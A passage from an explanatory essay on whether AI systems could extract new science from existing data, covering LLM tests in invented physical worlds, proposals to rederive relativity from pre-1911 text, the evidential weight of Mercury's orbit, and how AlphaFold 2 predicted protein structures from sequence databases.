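The totals of 6, 6 and 0 out of 15 understate how often the models found the rules. In the first world they inferred the right rules in 11 of the 15 trials. GPT-5.5 inferred them every time, but failed three trials because its list was repetitive or badly organised. Gemini's failures are more relevant here, because in four trials it went back to the ordinary law that force produces acceleration, although the observations contradicted it. In Aristotle's world, too, most failures came from using modern physics. Some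 of these were failures of vocabulary. For example, Zhang banned the concept of density, and Claude lost marks for calling things "denser".

In Decay World the models always predicted the right direction of change, but 23 of their 60 numerical predictions were wrong. In one observation, a spring's swing shrank from 10 cm to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, a loss of 1% a second. Models that went wrong typically assumed that the energy shrank at this rate and calculated the measured quantity from that. Because a spring's energy depends on the square of its swing, this would leave a swing of about 6 cm after 100 seconds. The models also often missed that the same rate applied to springs, cups of tea, spinning tops and orbits.

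A flaw in Decay World may partly explain the poor results. A ball thrown upwards at a speed 1% lower rises about 2% less, so its speed and its height can't both shrink by 1% a second. The observations may also not have been enough to determine some of the predictions. But the models reviewed their own work badly in all three worlds. In 22 of the 30 trials that contained a mistake in the first three steps, they reported no mistake. Five trials per model in each world are too few to rank the models.

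A later test let newer models gather their own observations. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, put twelve models in simulated rooms of balls and boxes. They altered one physical law in 14 of the rooms and didn't tell the models that anything was unusual. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the altered law and supported it with adequate experiments in 16.7% of its attempts, and the other eleven models never did both. Claude Opus 5 identified the law just as often, but never with evidence that satisfied the judge. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra to look for an altered law and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%. Allowing it 500 moves instead of 100 didn't help, because it usually stopped after about 40.

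In one room, a red ball and a blue ball changed colours when they collided, and changed back when they collided again. Either the balls were exchanging colours or each was flipping to the other colour. Both laws predict the same result whenever a red ball hits a blue one, so recording a thousand more of those collisions would not have shown which was right. GPT-6 Astra made two red balls collide, which would leave both red if they exchanged colours and turn both blue if they flipped. Both stayed red, which ruled out flipping.

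## Deriving relativity from text written before Einstein

Developers could train a model only on text from before Einstein's work and see whether it reaches his theories of relativity by itself. They could then compare the model's result with a human achievement, which isn't possible with Zhang's invented worlds because no scientist ever had to discover their laws.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, raised the best-known test of this kind in a 2025 interview with *TIME* and again in February 2026. According to IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT*, a transcript of his conversation at the Indian Institute of Science, he would train a system with a knowledge cutoff of 1911 and see whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He offered this as a test of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive abilities that people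 have. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) quotes him as saying of a success, "that would be AGI". He thought the systems of the day would fail and that success was a few years away.

*The Einstein Test*, a January 2025 preprint, had already proposed asking machines to repeat famous discoveries, and treated success as a strong sign of superintelligence. By May 2026 its proposers had worked out a procedure. A committee of experts picks a discovery that the system has never come across and assembles what people knew before that discovery. The testers then describe the problem that scientists of the time faced. The system may ask for experimental results, and the testers supply any that scientists could have obtained then. If it requests an experiment that was not feasible at the time, it may design its own approach, which the testers must carry out. The system passes if its answer is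 formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

A system that passed the test by requesting experiments would be good at science, but its success wouldn't show that the answer was already in the record. Hassabis's version comes closer to testing whether it was, because he mentions no experiments.

### What physicists had on record by 1911

Einstein's first theory of relativity, special relativity (1905), assumes that the laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at constant velocity, and that light in empty space has the same speed for all of them. Observers in relative motion therefore disagree about lengths and about how much time passes between two events.

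Much of the evidence for relativity predated Einstein's theory. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam of light along two perpendicular paths to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light waves. They found no sign of that motion. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* describes how Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by proposing that objects moving through it shrink just enough to hide the effect. In its final form, Lorentz's theory predicts the same measurements as Einstein's, so the data can't decide between them. Physicists chose Einstein's because it didn't need an ether that nobody could detect.

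Special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light, but Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance. So by 1911 anyone who accepted special relativity had reason to think that Newton's theory of gravity needed replacing, although it made excellent predictions.

Physicists also knew that all bodies fall at the same rate. Newton checked this with pendulums to one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös later checked it to one part in a billion (Zahavy, 2026, *LLMs can't jump*). In Newton's theory, bodies fall at the same rate because the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, and the theory treats that equality as a coincidence.

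The one known failure of Newton's law in the solar system was in Mercury's orbit. The long axis of the orbit slowly turns, and the pull of the other planets explains all but about 43 arcseconds of this turning per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Many astronomers blamed a hidden planet close to the Sun, which they called Vulcan, but they searched for it during eclipses and never found it.

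General relativity gives the extra turn per orbit as

6π*GM* / [*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)],

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, *a* is half the length of the ellipse and *e* measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to about a tenth of an arcsecond. Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. Astronomers already had every number in the formula in 1911, but nobody had the formula.

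Nobody had yet measured whether the Sun's gravity bends starlight. *Recovering Einstein Mature View of Gravitation* explains that Einstein's early prediction of the bending was half of his later one. He published the early figure in 1911. Rain spoiled an attempt to measure the bending during an eclipse in 1912, and war and clouds spoiled another in 1914. If the 1914 expeditions had succeeded, they would have contradicted his published figure. British astronomers made the measurement in 1919.

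### Models trained only on old text

Michael Hla tried such a test on a small scale in his Machina Mirabilis project (2026). He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. He then gave it four problems whose solutions led physicists to quantum theory and relativity. His prompts described the puzzling observations and pointed out which assumptions were open to question, and he used a modern model to grade the answers. His model occasionally made a correct statement, but Hla doubted that it was reasoning.

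The model was too weak to derive relativity from any text, so its failures reveal very little about whether the old texts support the theory. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested the basic version on school science questions, most of which offer four answers. It got 37% of the easier set right, compared with about 25% for guessing and 77% for a modern model of similar size.

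The model's correct statements are also hard to interpret. According to Luo and colleagues, Hla used examples that modern models had written freely to teach it to answer questions, and such examples can contain modern ideas. The judge also knew the right answers. If a model produces a hundred guesses and a judge who knows physics picks out the one good one, the judge has recognized the right answer, which is the step that worried Meno.

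Hla later moved the cutoff closer to Einstein's work. *GPT-1905*, which he wrote under the username mhla, describes a version with the same number of parameters, trained on about 40 billion tokens from before 1905. That text covers Lorentz's theory of electrons but not special relativity.

Two other projects trained larger models. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens published up to the end of 1930. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, with 7.24 billion parameters, from 54 billion tokens dated 1700 to 1913. They questioned all three models about 1,744 historical events and counted how often an answer showed real knowledge of the event:

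| Model | Cutoff | Knew of events before the cutoff | Knew of events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hla's model | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |

Under a stricter standard that also required the right year, the scores for earlier events fell to 5.6%, 6.2% and 34.5%, and almost all signs of later knowledge disappeared.

The last column probably understates how much later text got into the training data. TypewriterLM could describe only a fifth of the events before its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, the 0.6% of later events it described would imply that about 3% were in its training text. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event would usually appear in fewer documents than a famous earlier one.

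A test using relativity is especially vulnerable to leaks from misdated journals. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to library records that date a journal by the year it began. Later volumes of any journal founded before 1913 could therefore pass the filter, and most of the leading physics journals of Einstein's time were older than that. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) describes other ways that later text can get in, such as a new preface in a later edition of an old book. Talkie's developers built a classifier to catch such text, but the model still has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. If a model had read even one page about general relativity, deriving the theory would not show that it could have done so from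 earlier text alone.

Talkie can't be tested on relativity, because Einstein's theories were well known by its 1930 cutoff. Levine and colleagues suggest testing it on later inventions instead, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for photocopying, but they report no results. They measured how improbable the model found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The improbability rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests that the cutoff mostly worked, but the test isn't a good measure of reasoning, because texts written by 1930 may contain no evidence that the events of 1960 were more likely than the alternatives.

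Their programming test is more relevant. Talkie had been trained on no text about digital computers. The researchers showed it short Python programs and asked for new ones. Its few successes were single lines or small changes to the examples. In one, it was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. This is a very small but real inference about something new to it.

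### Why a stronger model is hard to test

Developers would like to train a stronger model only on old text, but the supply is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model like the original ChatGPT of 2022. Much of that text comes from scanned pages, and transcribing them introduces many errors. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Most of the text is also in English, while Einstein published in German.

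Present models are far more capable than Talkie, but they were trained on text that includes relativity. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that Talkie's basic version answered about 20% of knowledge questions about the past correctly, while Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash answered 98%. The gap would be wider on research problems in theoretical physics. *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a leading expert almost a day. GPT-6 Astra solved 49. In several cases the physicists had marked its answer wrong, then found the mistake in their own solutions.

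Telling such a model to forget what it knows works poorly. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) instructed older models to answer as if they knew nothing after a certain year, then asked whether some later event had happened. One model denied the event only 72% of the time, though better instructions raised this to 90%. On harder questions, the models had to work out what would follow if later events were unknown. GPT-4o answered half of these as someone in the past would, and only a quarter when told to think step by step. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning leads the model to recall the later facts. If so, this method is poorly suited to testing whether a model could derive relativity, which would take a great deal of reasoning.

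Another approach is to disguise the problem. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, rewrite known discoveries as puzzles without the technical vocabulary, so that a model has to work out the solution instead of reciting it. Relativity is hard to disguise. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a 20-billion-parameter model to choose which of two explanations reinterpreted the existing theory. One of the five cases set Einstein's relativity against Lorentz's ether. With the names left in, the model was right in 87% of 60 trials. With the names removed, it did no better than chance, except on relativity, where it was right every time because it recognised the algebra.

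### A learner with no error to reduce

Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that a better model trained on old text would still fail, at least if it were a language model of the present kind. His argument uses three types of inference that the philosopher Charles Peirce distinguished, of which only deduction guarantees its conclusion. If the rule is that ice melts in a warm room, *deduction* means applying it to a block of ice left in a warm room and concluding that there will be a puddle. *Induction* means inferring the rule from many blocks and puddles. *Abduction* means seeing an unexpected puddle and guessing that somebody left a block of ice there.

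Zahavy thinks AI is good at induction and rapidly mastering deduction, but that neither would have produced general relativity. A system trained by prediction learns by adjusting itself to reduce the difference between its forecasts and the data. Newton's law left almost no difference to reduce. The exception was Mercury's orbit, which an extra planet would have explained without any change to the theory of space and time.

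In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out an even simpler repair. Newton's law would give the right motion for Mercury if gravity weakened with the distance raised to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. Specifying the extra digits takes fewer than 30 bits, far fewer than the mathematics of curved space requires. A learner that used only data on the planets and penalized every added bit would have rated this repair highly.

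Hall's law would also make the Moon's orbit turn by about 140 extra arcseconds a century, which Ernest Brown's calculations of the Moon's motion ruled out in 1903. In 1906 Hugo von Seeliger proposed a more durable repair, a cloud of dust around the Sun, which many astronomers accepted. So the old records could eliminate some repairs to Newton's theory, but not all of them.

Zahavy points to a thought Einstein had in 1907 and later called the happiest of his life, that someone falling from a roof would not feel their own weight. Conversely, a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space would see objects behave as if they were falling. Objects released together from the same height would reach the floor at the same moment, whatever they were made of. Einstein concluded that gravity and uniform acceleration are locally the same thing, which is now called the *equivalence principle*.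 It explains why all bodies fall alike, which Newton's theory had left as a coincidence.

Zahavy thinks this step came from imagining a physical sensation that no words yet described. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* reports that he accepts that language models can do ordinary abduction, which picks the most likely of several known causes, as a doctor does. He thinks they cannot do the kind that invents a cause nobody has described. He suggests using a *world model*, which simulates an environment and lets an agent act in it, so that the agent could cut the lift's cable and see what happens.

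The part of the argument about prediction error is sound for a system that only fits measurements, and the Kepler experiments give it some support. But a conflict between theories can also reveal an error. Zahavy himself says that Einstein started from such a conflict, and that an AI searching the literature for contradictions could plausibly notice one. By 1905 it was possible to notice that Newton's instantaneous gravity conflicted with the limit set by the speed of light. So a system had a reason to abandon Newton's theory, provided it treated a contradiction between two successful theories as a mistake to be corrected.

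Finding a contradiction isn't enough to show how to correct it. In 1912 and 1913 Gunnar Nordström worked out a simpler theory of gravity in which gravity travels no faster than light and all bodies fall alike. It predicts that Mercury's orbit rotates backwards by about 7 arcseconds a century and that gravity does not bend starlight. A reasoner who wanted only to remove the contradiction might well have stopped at Nordström's theory.

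Zahavy's claim about sensation is weaker, because he offers no experiment for it and relies mostly on Einstein's account of his own thinking. The facts behind Einstein's "happiest thought" can be written in a sentence or two, and anyone who read that everything falls at the same rate could work out that things falling together would seem weightless to one another. The hard part was seeing that this mattered, and it is an open question whether a model needs a simulated body to do that.

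### How much Einstein needed

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson from the same history. Einstein is their main example in *If Anyone Builds It* of how much a reasoner can deduce from little data.

There are good arguments that special relativity could have been derived before Einstein. *On the Special Theory of Relativity and Electromagnetism* (2026) takes up an old suggestion that somebody should have found it by pure logic long before 1905, and reconstructs it with reasoning available in the 18th and 19th centuries. In 1910 Vladimir Ignatowski assumed that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion and that no place or direction is special. He showed that only two kinds of world are then possible, Newton's, which has no upper limit to speed, and one in which a single speed is the same for everybody. Finding out which world is ours, and what that speed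 is, takes measurements, which physicists had already made. Such reconstructions benefit from hindsight, because their writers know which assumptions will prove fruitful.

General relativity also follows from a few assumptions, once somebody has them. *General Relativity for Mathematicians* (2026) describes how Einstein wavered between candidate equations from 1912 to 1915, and how the mathematician David Hilbert reached the same equations by another route at almost the same time. In 1971 David Lovelock proved that if gravity is the curvature of four-dimensional spacetime, and its equations meet a few natural conditions, only two numbers in them remain free. One sets the strength of gravity. The other, the *cosmological constant*, affects how the universe expands. Nobody could have calculated its value from the other assumptions, and astronomers had no good evidence that it isn't zero until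 1998.

Zahavy therefore concedes that a modern language model, given the physical assumptions Einstein had by 1915, could plausibly derive the theory. It might do so faster than Einstein did. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly believed that the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. Einstein took two years to find the mistake. A system that can correct physicists' worked solutions should be good at catching errors like this.

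Einstein relied on more data than the phrase "little data" suggests. He required his equations to agree with Newton's wherever gravity is weak and things move slowly, and Newton's law summarises two centuries of observations of planets, moons and tides. He also used results from Eötvös's balance and the experiments behind the theory of light. He needed few new observations because earlier physicists had summarised the old ones so well. Any system that read their books would have the same advantage, but the webcam system watching an apple would not.

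Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, agree that Einstein started from principles and looked for evidence afterwards, and they see this as the skill AI lacks. They sort discoveries in physics into new solutions (such as a better weather forecast), new equations (such as Kepler's laws) and new frameworks (such as relativity). In July 2026 they found examples of AI producing new solutions and new equations, but no new frameworks. They say AI research has recently moved away from frameworks because developers have found that large networks can predict well without any explicit law.

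Shalyt and colleagues think AI can already be creative, and they cite recent mathematical discoveries as evidence. They think new ideas are easy to produce and the hard part is judging which strange idea deserves years of work. Einstein pursued his for about a decade. Language models learn to imitate typical text and then to please human raters, and Shalyt and colleagues argue that both kinds of training pull a model towards the consensus of a field. They propose training models to choose their own questions and to defend unpopular positions for longer, and using software to check whether a proposed theory is mathematically consistent.

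A more recent case is on the border of their third category. On 25 November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran released an 83-page theory of quantum gravity he developed with GPT-6 Astra, using about 400 million tokens. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) reports that the theory gives finite answers where earlier calculations gave infinite ones, and that reactions were mixed. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim pointed out problems the AI had introduced, and Peter Woit called it a publicity stunt. Because a human physicist led the work, it can't show whether a model would have chosen the problem.

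### When the question contains the answer

Shalyt and colleagues argue that formulating the question is often the discovery itself. If so, anyone who writes the question for a historical test may be making the discovery for the model.

Prompts differ in how much of the answer they give away. Suppose a physicist in 1900 took 64 things for granted, among them that gravity is a force and that time passes at the same rate for everyone. A prompt that points to the one false assumption supplies six bits of information. The model then only has to find a replacement, and for time there may be few alternatives. Hla's prompts gave this kind of help. The people who proposed the Einstein test recognise the danger and want testers to avoid highlighting facts that only hindsight shows to be crucial.

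The cutoff in Hassabis's test falls after Einstein had published some of the main ideas behind general relativity. Einstein published his thoughts on acceleration and gravity in 1907, and his 1911 paper on the bending of light starts from the equivalence principle. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a four-dimensional geometry in 1908, and mathematicians had already developed the tools for curved spaces. If a model were trained on everything in print to the end of 1911, in German as well as English, its training data would include the step that Zahavy considers impossible for it. It would be left with most of the work of 1912 to 1915, which he largely counts as deduction. The test would still be demanding, but it wouldn't settle his dispute with the optimists unless the cutoff fell before the end of 1907.

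Asking a model for a new theory of gravity is a large hint, because it reveals that the old one is wrong. In the 1840s, astronomers faced an anomaly in the orbit of Uranus similar to Mercury's, but that one didn't require a new theory. An unseen planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune where the calculations had put it. Hidden matter was a reasonable guess for Mercury because it had explained the orbit of Uranus. A model that rewrote the laws of physics whenever an orbit didn't match predictions would have been right about Mercury and wrong about Uranus. A fairer test would present both anomalies without indicating which one needs new laws. The experiment with disguised episodes was similar, and the model could choose correctly only when it recognised the history.

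### Whether old evidence counts

If a system did produce a new theory from old data, somebody would have to decide whether to believe it. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026) gives more weight to predicting a new result than to explaining a known one. On this view, general relativity's explanation of Mercury's orbit was a very good "postdiction", since nothing in the theory had been adjusted to produce the 43 arcseconds, but physicists still wanted a confirmed prediction, which they got from the 1919 eclipse.

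If Anyone Builds It calls the rule that only new observations count as evidence a "crutch", which people need because they fool themselves, or cheat, once they know the result. It argues that careful thinkers could tell from Mercury's orbit, well before the eclipse, that Einstein was right, and that waiting for the eclipse, which it puts at eight years, held up no real progress. Eight years is the time between Einstein's 1911 prediction, which was wrong by a factor of two, and the 1919 eclipse. The eclipse came less than four years after he finished the theory.

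Bayesian updating supports Yudkowsky and Soares on the main point, because the date of a measurement doesn't affect the calculation. Suppose that Seeliger's dust could explain any excess in Mercury's precession up to 100 arcseconds per century equally well. The probability of the value astronomers found, to the nearest arcsecond, would then be about 1% under the dust hypothesis, while general relativity predicts that value. The measurement would multiply the odds in favour of Einstein's theory by nearly 100, whether astronomers had made it in 1880 or 1920.

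In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out a problem with using Bayes' rule to explain how known evidence supports a new theory. Einstein already knew that Mercury's orbit rotates 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, so he would have given this a probability of 1, and updating on something already certain changes nothing. Taken literally, the rule implies that Mercury's orbit gave his theory no support. A common reply is that in November 1915 Einstein learned that his equations imply the 43 arcseconds. This was a mathematical fact, so a reasoner with unlimited computing power would have known it as soon as it thought of the equations.

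Physicists at the time seem to have behaved much as the Bayesian rule recommends. The historian Stephen Brush reported in 1989 that the eclipse brought the theory publicity, but that most scientists gave it no more weight as evidence than Mercury's orbit. The eclipse results were also less tidy than the precise agreement with the theory that If Anyone Builds It describes. Einstein predicted that light would bend by 1.75 arcseconds at the Sun's edge, and a Newtonian calculation gives half that. The two sets of photographs that the astronomers relied on gave 1.98 and 1.61. A third set gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian figure, but they discounted it because the telescope had lost focus. They had good reasons, but they still had to make a judgement about new data, and they made it knowing what each theory predicted.

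The rule against old evidence is useful even when nobody cheats. Einstein knew by the summer of 1915 that his earlier equations gave the wrong motion for Mercury, and he dropped them partly for that reason, so Mercury helped select the theory it later confirmed. This hardly matters with a handful of candidates. If a wrong theory has a 1% chance of matching Mercury's extra 43 arcseconds per century by luck, there is about a 5% chance that at least one of five wrong theories will match. But a superintelligence might try a million theories. About 10,000 wrong ones would then match, so a match would be only weak evidence for any one of them. Picking one theory out of a million takes about 20 bits of evidence, and a match with Mercury supplies fewer than seven.

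A careful reasoner could make up for missing evidence by using other old records, such as the motions of Venus and the Moon, and by preferring simpler theories. It could also build theories from some of the records and test the ones that fit against the rest. Those remaining records would test the theories as new data would, as long as no part of the system had already learned from them. This is hard to ensure for a model trained on almost everything written.

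Existing data sometimes can't settle which theory is right. Nordström's theory could be made to fit Mercury's orbit by adjusting the assumed amount of dust, but it couldn't be made to fit the eclipse photographs, because it predicted no bending of light and all three sets showed some. According to Science 2.0, physicists already have several mathematical frameworks for quantum gravity, including string theory, but no experimental evidence to choose between them. Chandrasekaran's theory reproduces Einstein's equations at low energies and the accepted formula for a black hole's entropy, a measure of its hidden disorder. Neither result gives experimental grounds for preferring it, because any serious rival would also have to reproduce Einstein's equations, and nobody has ever measured a black hole's entropy.

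## Protein shapes hidden in sequence databases

No one has yet fairly tested whether a machine could derive relativity from old texts. In biology, however, a machine has already used existing records to predict millions of unknown protein shapes, and laboratories have since measured enough of them to check its predictions.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 common kinds. Biologists write each kind as a letter, so a protein's *sequence* is a string of letters, typically a few hundred long. After a cell builds the chain, it folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its shape leaves a pocket for an iron-containing molecule that picks up and releases oxygen.

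### Why knowing the sequence was not enough

Around 1960 the American biochemist Christian Anfinsen treated the enzyme ribonuclease with chemicals that unfolded its chain and cut the four bridges holding it together, and the enzyme stopped working. When he removed the chemicals, the chain folded again and recovered nearly all its activity. The eight amino acids that form the bridges could have paired in 105 ways, but they returned to the original pairing. Nothing else in the test tube could have guided them, so the amino acid sequence must determine the shape, at least for a small protein in its normal surroundings.

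The sequence and the laws of physics therefore determine the shape, but nobody could work it out from them. If each amino acid could take only three positions relative to the one before it, a chain of 100 could form about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, add that simulating the molecules takes too much computing even for moderate-sized proteins, and that it is hard to produce accurate enough models of the physics.

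Biologists measured shapes instead, often by growing a crystal of the protein and recording how it scattered X-rays. Solving one structure could take months or years. By 2021 they had solved the structures of about 100,000 distinct proteins, while databases held billions of sequences. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) that decades of work had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins.

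### Positions that change together

Related species carry slightly different versions of the same protein, and these usually fold into nearly the same shape. Suppose a positively charged amino acid touches a negatively charged one and helps hold the protein together. A mutation that reverses one charge weakens the protein, and animals that carry it may leave fewer offspring. If a second mutation reverses the other charge, the attraction returns. Over millions of years, positions that touch therefore tend to change together.

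The table shows six positions of an invented protein in eight species. K is positively charged, E is negatively charged, and the other letters are neutral.

| Species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | G | K | L | S | E | V |
| Pig | G | E | L | T | K | V |
| Horse | G | K | L | T | E | V |
| Dog | G | E | L | S | K | V |
| Frog | G | K | I | S | E | A |
| Newt | G | E | I | T | K | A |
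| Trout | G | K | I | T | E | A |
| Carp | G | E | I | S | K | A |

Position 1 never changes, so it can't show a connection with any other position. Positions 2 and 4 both vary, but K appears with S as often as with T, so knowing one letter gives no information about the other. Positions 2 and 5 always carry opposite charges, so knowing one letter tells you the other, which is one bit of information. The obvious guess is that these two positions touch.

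Positions 3 and 6 match equally well, but the evidence that they touch is much weaker. The four mammals have L and V and the other four species have I and A, so one change at each position in a distant ancestor would explain all eight rows. Positions 2 and 5 must have changed together at least four times, since cow differs from pig, horse from dog, frog from newt and trout from carp.

Eight species are too few to identify the related pairs of positions in a real protein. A chain of 100 amino acids has 4,950 pairs of positions. If each position had one of two letters, chosen at random with equal probability in each species, about 39 unrelated pairs would match perfectly across eight species by chance. Across thirty species, the expected number falls to about 0.00001. Real positions don't vary this simply and real species share ancestors, so researchers usually want many more than thirty relatives.

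If position 2 touches 5 and 5 touches 9, then 2 and 9 may vary together without touching. Around 2010 researchers developed statistical methods that separate direct links from indirect ones. Lee and Porter (2026) report in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* that about 98% of the pairs linked in this way are close together in the folded protein. In 2011 Debora Marks, Chris Sander and colleagues used such links to work out the approximate shapes of 15 proteins without copying the known shape of any related protein. The sequence databases therefore contained information about shape, although the people who filled them had mostly been studying genes.

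### How AlphaFold 2 gets from relatives to a shape

AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) presented in 2020, first searches databases of more than two billion sequences for relatives of the protein. It lines them up as in the table above, an arrangement biologists call a *multiple sequence alignment*. It also looks for measured structures of related proteins to use as templates.

The network then works on two tables, one holding the alignment and the other holding an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. In each of 48 blocks in turn, patterns in the alignment change the pair entries, and the pair entries change how the network weighs the alignment. The designers also made it compare pairs in triangles. If position 2 is near 5 and 5 is near 9, then 2 and 9 can't be far apart, so entries that contradict each other have to change.

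Next, the network builds the shape. It treats each amino acid as a loose piece, starts them all at the same point, and moves and turns them to fit the pair table. The pieces don't have to stay joined while they move, so the network can improve one part of the protein without disturbing the rest. The whole procedure runs four times, with each run after the first starting from the previous result. The network also estimates how accurate each part of the predicted shape is.

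A table of distances fits a shape and its mirror image equally well, but real proteins come in only one of the two forms. AlphaFold 2 learned which one because its training scored each atom's position relative to the direction each amino acid faced.

DeepMind said in 2020 that it had trained the system on about 170,000 measured structures. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt the training set for an open copy of the program and counted about 132,000 distinct structures. The network also had to fill in hidden letters in the alignments. Jumper and colleagues then used a first version to predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins that nobody had measured, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on these and the measured structures. This resembles the self-training loop that Avestimehr and colleagues studied, without a reliable checker to keep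 out errors, but it still made the network considerably more accurate. The new network had to learn to reach the same predictions from fragments of each protein and alignments with fewer sequences.

### The results of 2020 and 2021

A contest called CASP tests predictions of protein structure. Since 1994 its organisers have given researchers the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have just solved but not yet published, then compared the researchers' predictions with the measured structures. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that predictions improved slowly from the mid-1990s to 2016 and that difficult proteins remained out of reach.

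In the CASP14 contest in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error in the position of a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), less than the width of a carbon atom, which is about 1.4 ångströms. The next best group's median error was 2.8 ångströms. Jumper and colleagues also tested AlphaFold 2 on 3,144 chains from structures released after its training data ended, excluding those with close relatives in that data, and found a median error of 1.46 ångströms. Entrants couldn't have memorised the CASP14 answers, so the contest was a better test than the rediscoveries of fish oil.

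DeepMind published the method in 2021, and its public database later grew to more than 200 million predictions. Randolph reports in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that John Moult, who co-founded CASP, said in 2020 that the problem of predicting a single protein's likely shape was "largely solved".

The program did much worse on proteins with few known relatives. Accuracy fell substantially when the alignment had fewer than about 30 sequences, and going beyond about 100 brought only small gains. Jumper and colleagues suspect that the network needs the relatives to find the rough shape and can refine it without them. *Dissecting AlphaFold2's capabilities with limited sequence information* reports scores of about 0.4 with little sequence information and 0.84 with full alignments, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

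### What the measured structures supplied

Most of the protein shapes that AlphaFold 2 predicted had been unknown, but many others were already known. Rothman (2023) writes in *Starting at Go* that the system was built on decades of experimental work. Ahdritz and colleagues tested how much of that work it needed by retraining their copy of AlphaFold 2 on less data. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by how closely distances within the predicted protein matched the measured ones.

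With the full training set, the network reached 0.83. With 10,000 chains chosen at random, less than a tenth of the data, it passed 0.81. With only 1,000 chains it reached 0.64, slightly above the median of 0.62 that the first AlphaFold achieved in the 2018 contest after training on over 100,000. Ahdritz and colleagues then removed whole classes of shape from the training data. Proteins are largely made of coils called helices and flat strands called sheets. A network trained almost entirely on proteins made of helices scored above 0.7 on proteins that contained both, although its training set included a few sheets.

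These networks had learned something general about how patterns in an alignment correspond to arrangements in space, since they can't have been retrieving stored shapes. 1,000 examples were enough for them to learn a rough form of it. Because their training was brief, they hadn't learned the rarer structural elements or the finer physics that the full version picks up.

Measured examples therefore worked as a prior, narrowing the range of shapes the network would consider for a given alignment, as knowing English narrows the possible readings of a cipher. They also reduced the computation needed. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could have deduced each shape from its sequence and quantum mechanics, without any examples. DeepMind could train AlphaFold 2 in about eleven days on 128 processor cores of specialised AI chips because the measurements supplied most of the information such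 a reasoner would have had to calculate.

AlphaFold 2 is strong evidence against Kelly's general claim that analyzing old records can't reveal new biology. It is weaker evidence against his claim about the human body, because a list of protein shapes doesn't explain how a cell behaves, let alone why people age.

Whether existing data were enough to solve protein folding, as optimists often claim, depends on the date. The public archive of protein structures opened in 1971 with seven entries and passed 10,000 around 1999. The results of Ahdritz and colleagues suggest that it may have held enough examples twenty years before AlphaFold 2, although its early entries repeat a few often-studied proteins and so are less useful for training than a random selection. But the sequence databases were then a tiny fraction of their present size. When Jumper and colleagues removed two collections rich in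 sequences from soil, seawater and other environments, accuracy in the CASP14 test fell by 6.1 points out of 100 on average, and by more than 20 for a few proteins. Those sequences were new observations, though not of any protein's shape. A superintelligence in 1972 would have lacked both the structures and the sequences it needed, but one in 2015 might have solved the problem several years early.

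### What more computing added

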